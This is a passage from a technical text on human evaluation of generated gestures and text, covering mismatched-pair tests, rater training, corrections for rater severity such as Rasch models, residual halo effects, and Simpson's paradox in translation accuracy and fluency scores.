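The baseline without access to the partner scored close to zero, as expected. SG was the best system for fit to speech, but raters slightly preferred the motion it generated for the wrong partner. The motion-capture score isn't a fair target here, because nobody can re-record a real person saying the same words to someone else. The mismatched human movements therefore came from a different conversation and fitted neither the partner nor the character's own speech.

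SH's score is significantly below zero, which is odd because a system that ignored the partner should score zero. Kucherenko and colleagues mention the artificial conversations as a possible cause. The test design may also have contributed. In the speech test, every movement serves as both a match and a mismatch, but in the partner test, the movements made for the wrong partner are always the mismatch. If those movements happened to look more human or livelier, nothing would cancel their advantage.

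### One movement with two soundtracks

In the 2025 benchmark by Nagy and colleagues, raters see the same motion twice, once with its own speech and once with another sentence in the same voice. They know that the motion is identical and only have to say which speech it fits better. Each sentence appears equally often as the right speech and the wrong speech, so a system's score doesn't rise because raters like a particular sentence.

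Even with this method, jerky movement can hide the fit and pull a system's score towards 50%, so Nagy and colleagues' claim that the measurements of the two qualities are "fully independent" is slightly too strong.

The score counts a clear preference twice and a slight preference once, and splits ties. It therefore can't be converted to $d'$ in the same way as the 2022 scores. If four of ten raters clearly prefer the matched version and six slightly prefer the mismatched one, the score is 8/14, or 57%, even though most raters chose the mismatched version.

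The original benchmark covered six systems, and the least realistic one tied for the best fit. In a 2026 update, Nagy and colleagues added a model called Seamless and collected more votes, bringing the total to 20,000. The table gives the updated results and what the systems' own papers had reported about fit.

| Source of motion | Realism (Elo) | Preference for right speech (95% interval) | Earlier result for fit, compared with real motion |
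|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless | 1112 | 75.1% (71–79) | – |
| Motion capture | 1118 | 73.9% (71–76) | – |
| DiffuseStyleGesture | 684 | 60.9% (58–64) | 4.1 out of 5, against 4.2 |
| HoloGest | 1064 | 60.0% (57–63) | 4.47 out of 5, against 4.61 |
| Semantic Gesticulator | 1056 | 57.3% (55–60) | semantic accuracy 0.41, against 0.37 |
| AMUSE | 818 | 51.8% (49–55) | won 35% of comparisons and lost 52% |
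| ConvoFusion | 1084 | 49.5% (47–52) | 2.97 out of 5, against 3.53 |
| RAG-Gesture | 1066 | 49.1% (46–52) | preferred 44.6% of the time |

Nagy and colleagues count five of the six original systems whose developers had reported fit close to or better than that of human recordings. They think the difference arose mainly because earlier studies let realism influence the scores. HoloGest's developers, for example, had reported a clear lead over DiffuseStyleGesture in fit, 4.47 to 3.91, but the lead disappeared when raters compared each system only with itself. HoloGest still looks far more human than DiffuseStyleGesture, so its realism may well explain the earlier result.

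Other differences could also have lowered the scores. Most of the systems had to be adapted to a new set of recordings. The developers of Semantic Gesticulator entered it without the component that looks up meaningful gestures, so its score is weak evidence of how the full system would perform. The sentences were different, and some of the earlier studies had asked specifically about meaning.

Seamless, a system with 250 million parameters, matched motion capture on both realism and fit, even though its developers trained it on a different dataset from the one used in the benchmark. The other systems' low scores therefore don't reflect a general limit on what generated gestures can do. However, Nagy and colleagues point out that the human recordings contain tracking errors and that some actors gesture less expressively than others, so a system can match the recordings without producing perfect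 gestures.

### Specificity and appropriateness

A mismatching test measures specificity, which is how much better an output fits its own input than it fits another input. An output can be appropriate without being specific.

The formula that split the probability of an output into two terms shows why. Take one output $x$, its own input $c$ and another input $c'$. Subtracting the formula for $c'$ from the formula for $c$ gives

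$$\log p(x \mid c) - \log p(x \mid c') = \log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c)} - \log \frac{p(c' \mid x)}{p(c')}$$

The term $\log p(x)$, which corresponds roughly to human-likeness, cancels. But if an output suits every input equally well, the two remaining terms are equal and their difference is zero.

Suppose viewers would rate one system's gestures 80 out of 100 for fit, whether the gestures were paired with their own speech or with any other speech. A second system's gestures would get 50 with their own speech and 30 with other speech. The first system would score 50% in a mismatching test and the second well above that, although most audiences would presumably rather watch the first.

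Nagy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They expect it to affect rhythm more than meaning, because people move in several rhythms at once and the same movement can seem to fit many sentences. A gesture that shows the size of a fish fits far fewer. Even so, when raters ticked reasons for their choices, they chose rhythm and timing most often. This was not for lack of meaningful gestures, since about 59% of the clips contained at least one.

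Whether an evaluator wants gestures to be specific to the speech depends on what the gestures are for. A background character in a game can use gestures that suit any speech, but such gestures add little information when a character has to explain something. Kucherenko and colleagues doubt that they improve communication, which is one of the main reasons for generating gestures.

An evaluator who wants to measure both specificity and overall fit can ask raters to score the matched and mismatched clips instead of choosing between them. *Gesture Evaluation in Virtual Reality* (2025) did this with three gesture systems, showing raters both clips at once. The gap between the scores measures specificity, and the matched clip's score gives some idea of overall fit. In the 2020 contest, the actor's gestures scored 81 with the right speech and 25 points lower with the wrong speech. The matched clip's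 score also reflects realism, though, so only the gap is a controlled measurement.

### Ceilings, ties and sample size

Even motion capture scores only about 74%. Real gestures often go fairly well with other sentences from the same person, and the organisers made the mismatches hard to detect. In 2022 and 2023, both the matched and mismatched movements always began at the start of a phrase. If the mismatched movement had begun in the middle of a pause, raters could have spotted many mismatches just by noticing when the hands started to move.

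The difficulty of the mismatches therefore limits how high any system can score. A system that scores 60% against hard mismatches might score 75% against easy ones, and both scores could be accurate. Scores from different tests are comparable only if the mismatches are similar. Within each test, human recordings provide a reference. The 74% in the 2025 benchmark does not replicate the 74% for motion capture in 2022, because the two tests used different recordings, kinds of mismatch and scoring rules.

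A score of 50% can also mean several things. The gestures may suit any speech, they may ignore the speech and suit it badly, or the character may hardly move. In a motion-mismatching test, two clips of a nearly still character look the same, so raters answer "equal". If 90% of the responses are ties, the evaluator should watch the clips before concluding anything about the system's timing. The number of ties is therefore worth reporting alongside the score.

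Mismatching tests need many responses because the differences are small and ties provide little information. In 2023, the human-likeness study used a stricter correction for multiple comparisons, yet it found significant differences between 93 of 105 pairs of conditions, compared with 56 for fit to speech. The systems probably differed less in fit, but detecting smaller differences requires a more sensitive test.

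By a rough calculation, if about a fifth of the answers are ties, as for FSH, an evaluator needs about 630 responses to have an 80% probability of distinguishing a true score of 55% from chance at the usual 5% level. Distinguishing a system at 60.5% from one at 57.1% takes about 2,600 responses for each system. The actual numbers would be higher if raters differ consistently from one another or if a few clips account for most of the result. The 2022 contest collected 873 responses for FSH, which was enough to show that FSH was better than chance but probably too few to distinguish it reliably from FSA.

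More answer options help as long as raters use them in similar ways. A slight preference is more informative than a tie. However, counting clear preferences double gives extra influence to raters who readily choose "clearly", and a choice between two clips is supposed to reduce that kind of response bias.

### Building a test

Someone with a set of gesture systems and human recordings could proceed as follows.

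1. Choose more clips than seems necessary. Nagy and colleagues used 108, while the GENEA contests used between 40 and 48 for fit to speech. A larger set makes it less likely that a few unusual sentences decide the result. If the aim is to test meaning or emotion, choose speech where people gesture meaningfully or speak with strong feeling.

2. Pair each clip with a wrong input. For four clips of the same speaker, the movements 1, 2, 3 and 4 can go with the speech from 2, 3, 4 and 1. Every sentence is then right once and wrong once. Start both soundtracks at the beginning of a sentence and make them equally long.

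3. Swap the sound and keep the motion if possible. Hide the character's mouth, because lips that don't match the words would give away the answer. If the sound has to stay the same, as in the partner test, let every movement serve as both a match and a mismatch.

4. Include human recordings to find the practical ceiling. It also helps to include a condition that can't fit its input, such as human movements randomly assigned to sentences and then treated as if they were a system's output. It should score about 50%. If it doesn't, there is a fault in the pairing or the scoring.

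5. Show one pair at a time, put the matched version on the left or right at random, and ask which fits better. Offer clear and slight preferences and a tie, and ask for reasons afterwards.

6. Check that people are listening. In the 2025 benchmark, part of the soundtrack in some clips was replaced by a synthetic voice telling raters which answer to choose. Other clips displayed the instruction as text. Nagy and colleagues placed these messages a few seconds into the clip, to catch people who watched only the beginning, and excluded anyone who failed a check.

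7. Report the number of each type of answer as well as the score. To calculate the margin of error, resample whole raters instead of single answers, since answers from the same person tend to be alike.

8. Measure human-likeness in a separate, silent test. The mismatching test can't show whether anyone would mistake the character's movements for a real person's.

An evaluator can choose a more specific mismatch to find out what kind of fit a system has achieved. For example, replacing the original sentence with one in the same voice but a different mood would make the score depend more on emotion. The two sentences would still differ in rhythm and meaning, so a high score wouldn't prove that the system had got the emotion right.

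### Use in recent studies

None of the 26 papers that Nagy and colleagues surveyed used mismatching or any other way to stop realism from affecting judgements of fit. The organisers of the new leaderboard have adopted mismatching. GENEA Workshop's *About the Leaderboard* explains that each system can be tested separately. A new entry therefore doesn't have to be compared directly with the others for fit, whereas a realism test has to compare systems with one another.

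Many developers still compare different systems directly. In *SiGnature* (2026), 32 people watched pairs of seven-second clips comparing the new system with another system or real motion, and answered questions about realism, rhythm and meaning for each pair. Each person saw eight pairs, and there were four alternatives to the new system, so each comparison received 64 answers per question. A result near 50% therefore has a margin of error of about 12 points, before allowing for repeated answers from the same person. A system could also lead on rhythm or meaning because its motion looks more realistic.

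*RoboGesture* used more raters, with 100 people judging 40 pairs each. All the systems in a comparison had the same speech, so differences between sentences could not affect the result, but their movements differed and so did the realism of those movements. More responses make the result more precise but do not remove the influence of realism.

*Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* goes further towards separating the two qualities by testing them in separate studies, with the sound off for human-likeness. In the study with sound, raters gave each clip one to seven stars for timing and for its match to the content. To show that they were listening, they also answered questions about what the character had said. But they could still see how lifelike each clip was, as could the raters in 2020 who scored gestures paired with the wrong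 speech above every system's gestures.

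## Calibrating the raters

Mismatched pairs work only when the evaluator can swap inputs and only needs raters to choose between two versions. Scoring each output depends more on the raters, who differ in strictness, attention and how they interpret each question. Training can reduce some of these differences before the test, and statistical models can adjust for others afterwards.

### Practice with all four combinations

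Practice items can show raters that lifelike movement doesn't always fit the speech, and that movement can fit without looking lifelike. For gestures, an evaluator can make every combination from recordings of a real person:

| | With its own speech | With speech from another recording |
|---|---|---|
| Original movement | Looks human, fits | Looks human, doesn't fit |
| Same movement, made jerky | Looks artificial, fits | Looks artificial, doesn't fit |

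Raters score each item on both scales, then see the intended answers and a short explanation, for example that the hands move jerkily but still land on the stressed words. The jerkiness must not change the gestures' timing. Dropping every other frame would probably preserve it, but freezing the character for half a second would not. For a prompt that asks for an elephant, a flawless ant and a five-legged elephant would likewise show raters the difference between the two scales.

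Practising on examples can correct raters' misunderstanding of the questions, but a few minutes of practice is unlikely to outweigh what they have learned from a lifetime of watching people talk.

### Anchors, references and checks

Labelled anchors describe what each score means, so that a "4" doesn't depend entirely on each rater's idea of a 4. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed scores that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries for OpenAI. For coherence, a 1 meant impossible to understand and a 7 meant perfectly clear. For accuracy, a summary with even one statement that wasn't in the article could score no higher than 5.

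Even with these descriptions, the raters agreed only moderately. Their kappa, calculated with partial credit for near misses, was 0.50 for accuracy and 0.31 for coherence. These figures would be higher if the raters had given fewer 7s, because giving the same score so often makes agreement by chance more likely. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of search-dog handlers, found that a written list of levels was not enough for some raters, and suggests letting them see and discuss examples of each level.

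The layout of the anchors can cause problems too. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) found that, in the marking of school narrative writing, a typical grid of criteria and levels produced scores that most researchers would have attributed to a halo effect. An evaluator with two scales can write the labels for each scale to fit its question, rather than filling in matching cells of a grid.

A hidden human reference is a recording of a real person that raters score without knowing what it is. Subtracting each rater's score for the reference from their score for a system makes strict and generous raters comparable, but it also adds any error in the reference score to the result. A system can score higher than the reference, as the 2022 gesture contest showed.

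Hiding human clips among the generated ones, some with the right speech and some with the wrong speech, helps check appropriateness ratings. If a rater gives the matched clips 82 for appropriateness and the mismatched clips 80, those scores mostly reflect something other than appropriateness. Raters need several clips of each kind, because a real gesture sometimes suits the wrong sentence.

Attention checks catch people who aren't watching or listening. They don't catch a careful rater who consistently gives lifelike clips higher scores for fit.

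### What training changes

Most research on rater training comes from job appraisal, where managers score employees on several qualities. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) describes four kinds. Error training warns raters about halo and other biases. Dimension training explains what each quality means, and observation training teaches people to notice and remember behaviour. In frame-of-reference training, raters score examples, compare their scores with those of experts and discuss the differences. Practice with the four combinations is a form of frame-of-reference training.

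Frame-of-reference training has the best evidence behind it. A 1994 meta-analysis found it improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included over four times as many studies and found a smaller improvement of 0.50. Accuracy in these studies usually means closeness to experts' scores, so part of the improvement may just be raters learning to agree with the experts.

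Warning people about halo works less well. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, had 123 students rate videos of actors doing two jobs at scripted levels of performance. Training significantly reduced halo, though unevenly across the jobs, but did not make the ratings more accurate. A rater who has learned to avoid similar scores can spread the scores out even for someone who is good at everything. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, a meta-analysis of ten studies with 1,096 participants, found an average correlation of only 0.05 between accuracy and measures of halo, leniency and restricted range, so a fall in halo is poor evidence that the ratings have improved.

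Combining methods may help. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested separate and combined programmes on 85 students and 42 employees. Those who received the combined programme gave task performance ratings closest to the experts', but the student groups had only 15 to 19 people each.

Raters can agree with one another and still show halo, because a shared bias can make their ratings similar. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* (2026) describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed significantly but still showed halo and leniency.

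### Removing severity afterwards

The simplest correction standardises each rater's scores. If rater $j$ gives item $i$ a score of $x_{ij}$, and that rater's scores have mean $\bar{x}_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$, the corrected score is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j}{s_j}$$

Subtracting each rater's mean score removes differences in severity, and dividing by the rater's standard deviation removes differences in how much of the scale people use. The evaluator does this separately for human-likeness and appropriateness, because a rater may be strict about the first and generous about the second.

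Standardising assumes that everyone rated an equally good set of items. If one rater saw mostly human recordings, standardising lowers those recordings' scores. It also gives too much influence to a rater who sees no difference between clips and picks 3 or 4 at random, because it spreads those guesses as widely as a careful rater's scores.

Differences in rater severity don't always need correcting. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative work by teams, four raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Because each rater scored every submission, these differences cancelled out when the researchers compared teams. But they lowered Krippendorff's alpha, which counts differences in severity as disagreement, to near zero, even though the raters' team scores correlated at 0.35 to 0.55.

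When raters score different items, a model can estimate severity and quality together. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, use

$$x_{ij} = q_i + b_j + v_j\,\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ is the quality of the item, $b_j$ is the rater's bias (negative for a severe rater), $v_j$ is the rater's inconsistency and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random noise with a variance of 1. The biases have to add up to zero, so the model can't reveal that everyone was too generous.

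The ITU's recommendation P.913 gives a one-pass method for estimating each rater's bias. The evaluator averages the scores for each item, subtracts that average from every score for the item, and then averages the differences for each rater. If a rater scores 0.4 points below the item averages on average, the evaluator adds 0.4 to all of that rater's scores.

That step does nothing about raters who answer at random. An older ITU standard, BT.500, has a rule for rejecting them, which removes a rater if at least 5% of their scores are outliers and the outliers are split fairly evenly between high and low. When Li and colleagues applied the rule to a Netflix dataset in which a software fault had shuffled four people's scores among the videos, it rejected three of the four.

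Li and colleagues keep every rater and weight each one by $1/v_j^2$, where $v_j$ is the rater's inconsistency. A rater with an inconsistency of 0.5 gets a weight of 4, and one with an inconsistency of 1 gets a weight of 1. The method re-estimates quality, bias and inconsistency in turn until the values settle. Even after a penalty for its extra parameters, it fitted all 22 public datasets in the study better than plain averages or either standard. Its errors also grew more slowly than theirs when the researchers shuffled the scores of more and more raters.

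The ITU later merged P.913 into another recommendation, P.910, as NTIA's *History of P.910* explains. A 2023 edition of P.910, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications*, includes consistency weighting under the name "bias-subtracted consistency-weighted MOS". The ITU has since replaced that edition.

Using the model for two axes means estimating a separate quality, bias and inconsistency for each. The appropriateness axis may also need a term for how ambiguous each sentence is. Some sentences suit many gestures and others only a few, so raters will probably find appropriateness harder to judge for some sentences than for others. *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* (2016), which describes an earlier form of the model, estimated the ambiguity of each video scene in this way.

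### The many-facet Rasch model

The additive model treats a step from 1 to 2 as equal to a step from 4 to 5, and lets a generous rater go above the top of the scale. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, avoids both problems by predicting the probability of each category:

$$\log \frac{P_{idjk}}{P_{idj(k-1)}} = \theta_i - \delta_d - \rho_j - \tau_k$$

$P_{idjk}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives item $i$ category $k$ on scale $d$. The ratio of this probability to that of the next category down rises with the item's quality ($\theta_i$) and falls with the difficulty of scoring well on the scale ($\delta_d$), the rater's severity ($\rho_j$) and the difficulty of the step between the two categories ($\tau_k$).

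Suppose a rater choosing between 4 and 5 for a clip picks 5 half the time. A rater one unit less severe picks 5 about 73% of the time. If the first rater picks 5 for a better clip 95% of the time, the second picks it 98% of the time. The same difference in severity changes ratings less near the top of the scale, where there is little room for them to rise.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish let the steps differ between raters, which also accounts for raters who avoid the ends of the scale. In the raw averages for the OpenAI summaries, the model T5 ranked highest among the AI systems. After the correction, two systems trained with human feedback ranked above T5 and even above the human-written summaries. One of them had been at a disadvantage because its raters were severe and kept to the middle of the scale.

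Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept. They fitted a separate model to each system because they could not estimate a joint one. Each fit needs its own zero point, so the new ranking is less certain than it looks.

All such models need overlap in what the raters score. If one group of raters scores only system A and another scores only system B, low scores could come from a bad system or a strict group, and no calculation can separate the two. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per output, with items shared across groups.

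The basic model also gives each rater one severity for the whole test. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that raters can be harsher on some subjects than others, change during a session and be influenced by what they have just rated.

If human-likeness and appropriateness are entered into the model as two scales, each clip still has only one quality, $\theta_i$, for both. The term $\delta_d$ can make appropriateness harder to score well on in general, but it can't describe a clip that looks very human and doesn't fit. Assuming a single quality suited the OpenAI data reasonably well, because the four scores for each summary rose and fell together. Here it would remove the distinction that the evaluator wants to measure.

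The direct solution is to fit one model for human-likeness and another for appropriateness, which gives each output two quality estimates and each rater two severity estimates. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) does the same for separate aspects of language learners' essays.

### Residual halo

A score's residual is what remains after a model accounts for item quality and rater severity. Suppose a clip averages 60 for human-likeness and 40 for appropriateness, and a rater usually scores 5 points below the others on both scales. The expected scores are 55 and 35, so if the rater gives 70 and 50, both residuals are +15. Residual halo is the correlation between the human-likeness residuals and the appropriateness residuals. In a Rasch model, the evaluator first divides each residual by its predicted standard deviation.

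A simple example shows why the raw correlation is not enough. Let human-likeness and fit be completely independent across items. On each scale, item quality contributes a variance of 1.0, severity 0.5 and noise 0.5. Each rater is equally severe on both scales:

$$H_{ij} = h_i + s_j + e_{ij}, \qquad A_{ij} = a_i + s_j + e'_{ij}$$

The only term that the two scores share is $s_j$, so their covariance is 0.5. Pooling everyone's ratings gives a correlation of

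$$\frac{0.5}{1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5} = 0.25$$

The correlation comes entirely from strict raters giving low scores on both scales and generous raters giving high scores on both. If everyone has rated the same items, subtracting each rater's average on each scale removes $s_j$, and the correlation drops to zero.

Now suppose that raters also form a general impression of each clip, which adds the same amount to both scores. This impression differs from rater to rater and accounts for 0.2 of the 0.5 noise variance. The raw covariance is then 0.7 and the correlation 0.35. Centring each rater's scores reduces the correlation to 0.2/1.5, or 0.13. It doesn't remove the impressions, because they vary from clip to clip and don't show up in the rater's average. Removing item quality as well raises the correlation to 0.2/0.5, a residual halo of 0.40.

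| | Raw correlation | After centring raters | After removing item quality too |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halo | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Each rater has different impressions | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| All raters have the same impressions | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0 |

In the last row, the impression accounts for 0.2 of the item variance rather than of the noise. If everyone thinks smooth clips are better timed, those clips get higher average fit scores, and the model counts the increase as quality. The data would look the same if the two qualities really had a correlation of 0.2. A residual halo of zero therefore doesn't show that realism has no effect on the fit scores. Mismatched pairs avoid this problem.

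Using one $\theta_i$ for both axes would also distort the measurement of halo. A clip that looks human but doesn't fit would get an estimated quality in the middle, leaving positive residuals for human-likeness and negative ones for fit. This lowers the correlation between the two sets of residuals and can hide halo.

Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, tried to identify individual raters who show halo. Their model sorts raters into two classes, those who treat some criteria as harder than others and those who apply one general standard to everything. It flagged three of 12 trained raters for halo in one of two studies of German essays, but fitted the data no better than an ordinary Rasch model. It also relies on the criteria differing in difficulty, so it would have little basis for separating the two classes if human-likeness and appropriateness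 were about equally hard to score well on.

### Trained raters and crowd workers

Large testing organisations employ many trained markers, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that some research has found few large rater effects among them. AI developers often use smaller groups of crowd workers or temporary staff, where a few unusual raters can change the result.

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted Rasch models to ratings that three experts and five crowd workers gave to 1,600 news summaries. The human estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.41 with those from a panel of AI models. Using only the experts' ratings raised the correlation to 0.69. The crowd ratings may have been noisier, or the AI models may share the experts' preferences.

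Experts can still show halo effects. *Detecting Halo Effects across Rubric Criteria in L2 Writing Assessment* found no sign of them in four of five specially trained essay raters. However, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found residual halo in trained essay markers whose average severity differed by no more than 1% of the score range.

Sunkavalli's figures also show how much the measure depends on the analysis. The markers' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.26 when the analysis included only humans, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included AI models. The AI models probably dominated the estimates of essay quality in the second analysis, so anything only the humans saw in an essay stayed in their residuals. An evaluator can compare raters within one analysis, but there is no general threshold for acceptable halo.

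### Disagreement worth keeping

Even careful raters can disagree about appropriateness. One may find broad gestures unsuitable for a speech of condolence, while another expects them from a grieving speaker. *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations for observing medical trainees with patients, says that assessors apply different criteria to the same performance, which isn't necessarily unhelpful if good evidence supports those criteria.

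Consistency weighting doesn't distinguish this kind of disagreement from guessing. Suppose seven of ten raters mostly agree and have an inconsistency of 0.5, while the other three hold a different view and have an inconsistency of 1. Those three are 30% of the raters but receive only 3/31, or about 10%, of the weight. If they represent 30% of the audience, the weighted score underrepresents their view.

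Repeating a few clips later in the test helps identify raters who are guessing. Someone who scores a clip 20 and then 75 was probably guessing, but someone who scores it 20 both times, when the average is 75, probably means it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend such checks, along with asking the same question in different words. They also show that, in data on whether AI responses were harmful, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. An evaluator who excludes raters should therefore report the results with and without them.

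Having raters repeat their ratings can't reveal that they understand the question differently. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can be consistent. A rater who always judges fit by rhythm would also be consistent. Asking raters for their reasons can expose these differences, and a more specific question can remove them.

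Training can also remove disagreement that the evaluator should have measured. If raters practise until their scores match an expert's on borderline gestures, they learn the expert's taste. Practice items for appropriateness should therefore have answers that hardly anyone would dispute, such as a character who waves goodbye while saying hello to nobody, and who gestures through a long silence. For borderline cases, the evaluator can report the spread of scores as well as the average. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues go further, using a model with several underlying qualities to analyse differences between annotators as information instead of error.

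## Testing whether the two scores are separate, and reporting both

Human-likeness and appropriateness scores usually rise and fall together, but this doesn't prove that raters confused the two questions. Some systems are better at both, and some inputs make both easier. For example, a short, plain sentence is easy to translate accurately and naturally. Raters can also add to the correlation by being similarly harsh or lenient on both questions, or by letting one judgement influence the other (a halo effect).

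In *Machine Translation between English and Syriac (East Syriac Dialect)* (2026), eleven native speakers rated one system's translations of 20 sentences for adequacy and fluency, and the two scores correlated at 0.865 across all 220 pairs of ratings. This correlation could arise because some raters were stricter than others, because some sentences were harder to translate, or because raters formed one general opinion of each translation and used it for both scores. Differences between systems can't explain it, because only one system was rated.

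### Finding where the correlation comes from

Averaging the scores in different ways helps separate these causes. It works best if every rater scores the same outputs and every system gets the same inputs.

| Compare | Scores to correlate | What a positive correlation suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Each rater's average on each scale | Some raters are stricter on both scales |
| Inputs | Averages over systems and raters | Some inputs are easier in both respects |
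| Systems | Averages over inputs and raters | Some systems are better at both |
| Outputs for the same input | Averages over raters, minus the input's and system's usual level | Outputs that are better in one way are better in the other, or all raters share a halo |
| Single ratings | Residuals, after removing output quality and rater severity | Residual halo |

For the Syriac translations, an evaluator could average each score over the 11 raters and correlate the 20 pairs of sentence averages. If that correlation were high and the residual correlation close to zero, the sentences would probably be the reason the two scores correlate. A high residual correlation would suggest that the raters were the reason.

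Correlations between systems need a lot of systems. With four, even a correlation of 0.9 isn't significant at the 5% level.

### Simpson's paradox in translation

Callison-Burch and colleagues found adequacy and fluency scores so highly correlated that they doubted the distinction. Other translation researchers expect the two to trade off, because conveying every detail of the source can make a translation stilted. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, found both patterns in the same data. They analysed 11,219 passages, mostly single sentences, from contests run by the translation workshops between 2020 and 2023, with about ten translations of each. Accuracy and fluency correlated at +0.39 across the whole collection, but most of the correlations among translations of the same passage were negative.

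In Simpson's paradox, a relationship that holds within groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. Here each group is a set of translations of one passage, such as these German versions of "I issued you a refund of the book":

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | 24.3 | 24.7 |
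| Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | 25.0 | 23.0 |

"Gab" only means "gave", which is less exact than "issued". The last version has the exact verb, but in a past tense that German speakers mostly keep for formal writing.

Lim and colleagues plot all the translations of this sentence together with those of two longer passages, one about a development organisation in Ghana and one about distant galaxies. The correlation is −0.76 for the refund sentence, −0.59 for the Ghana passage and −0.67 for the galaxy passage, but +0.14 for all three sets together.

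The sign changes because some passages are harder than others. The refund translations average 23.9 for accuracy and 24.6 for fluency, while the Ghana translations average 23.3 and 24.1. Within each set the points slope downwards, but a set that is lower on one axis tends to be lower on the other too. In general, if $\bar A_i$ and $\bar F_i$ are the average accuracy and fluency for passage $i$, then

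$$\operatorname{Cov}(A,F) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}(\bar A_i, \bar F_i)}_{\text{between passages}} + \underbrace{\overline{\operatorname{Cov}_i(A,F)}}_{\text{average within passages}}$$

with each passage weighted by its number of translations. A positive covariance between passages can outweigh a negative one within them.

Lim and colleagues calculated accuracy and fluency scores from marked errors rather than from ratings on two scales. Annotators marked the errors in each translation and gave each one a type and a severity. Every translation started with 25 points on each axis and lost 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a punctuation mistake, with a minimum of zero. Errors of accuracy and terminology lowered the accuracy score, and errors of fluency, style and local convention lowered the fluency score.

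This method adds up penalties over a passage, so a long passage has more chances to lose points on both axes, which can make the overall correlation more positive. Within a passage, the method can create a negative correlation. Suppose every translation of the passage contains one slightly odd word that could count as either a mistranslation or a fault of style. If the annotator calls it a mistranslation, the translation gets 24 for accuracy and 25 for fluency. If the annotator calls it a fault of style, the scores are 25 and 24. The correlation is then −1, although all the translations are equally good. Raters with two scales could mark the odd word down on both, so their scores might correlate quite differently.

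The negative relationship within passages is also slight. When Lim and colleagues compared the correlations with those from randomly re-paired scores, the t statistic was −3.3, which across thousands of passages means an average difference of well under a tenth of a standard deviation. In a corpus of translations by Russian learners, they again found a negative relationship within passages, but the overall correlation was also negative (−0.09), so combining the passages did not reverse the sign. Well over half of those translations had perfect scores for accuracy or fluency, which left little variation to correlate.

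Selection can also produce a negative correlation. In the earlier formula for an output $x$ and its input $c$, $p(x)$ corresponds roughly to fluency and $p(c \mid x)$ to accuracy, and for one source sentence their product is proportional to $p(x \mid c)$. If people and systems submit only good translations, $p(x \mid c)$ doesn't vary much, so a translation that is higher on one of the two has to be lower on the other. Lim and colleagues used this argument to predict the trade-off, and they found it far more clearly in a translation model's probabilities than in the annotators' scores. The argument applies to any outputs picked for their total quality, so a negative correlation among the finalists of a contest is poor evidence that raters judged the two questions separately.

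### Correcting for unreliable scores

Random error weakens correlations, so noisy ratings can make two qualities look more separate than they are. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies ideas from educational testing to evaluating generated text. A score's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences instead of random error. The correlation between two scores can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Dividing the observed correlation by this limit estimates what the correlation would be without random error.

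Suppose human-likeness scores have a reliability of 0.70, appropriateness scores have a reliability of 0.60, and the two correlate at 0.50. The corrected correlation is

$$\frac{0.50}{\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.60}} = 0.77$$

The raw figure suggests that the scores share a quarter of their variance, and the corrected figure suggests about 60%. The correction is larger for noisier ratings. With the reliabilities that Müller and colleagues found for single ratings, 0.12 for humanness and 0.30 for accuracy, even two scales measuring the same thing could have correlated at 0.19 at most.

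To estimate reliability, the evaluator needs at least two independent ratings of each output on each scale. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated, which is false if each rater shows a halo effect. In the earlier example with independent qualities and a different general impression for each rater, the correlation was 0.13 after centring the raters. Each scale had a reliability of 0.67, so the correction would raise the correlation to 0.20, even though the true correlation was zero. The evaluator can avoid this error by correlating human-likeness scores from half the raters with appropriateness scores from the other half.

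### Comparing raters with each other and with themselves

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix in 1959. It contains the correlations between several qualities, each measured in several ways. Xiao and colleagues treat each rater as a separate method. An example with invented numbers might look like this:

| | Human-likeness, rater 1 | Fit, rater 1 | Human-likeness, rater 2 |
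|---|---|---|---|
| Fit, rater 1 | 0.55 | | |
| Human-likeness, rater 2 | 0.65 | 0.25 | |
| Fit, rater 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

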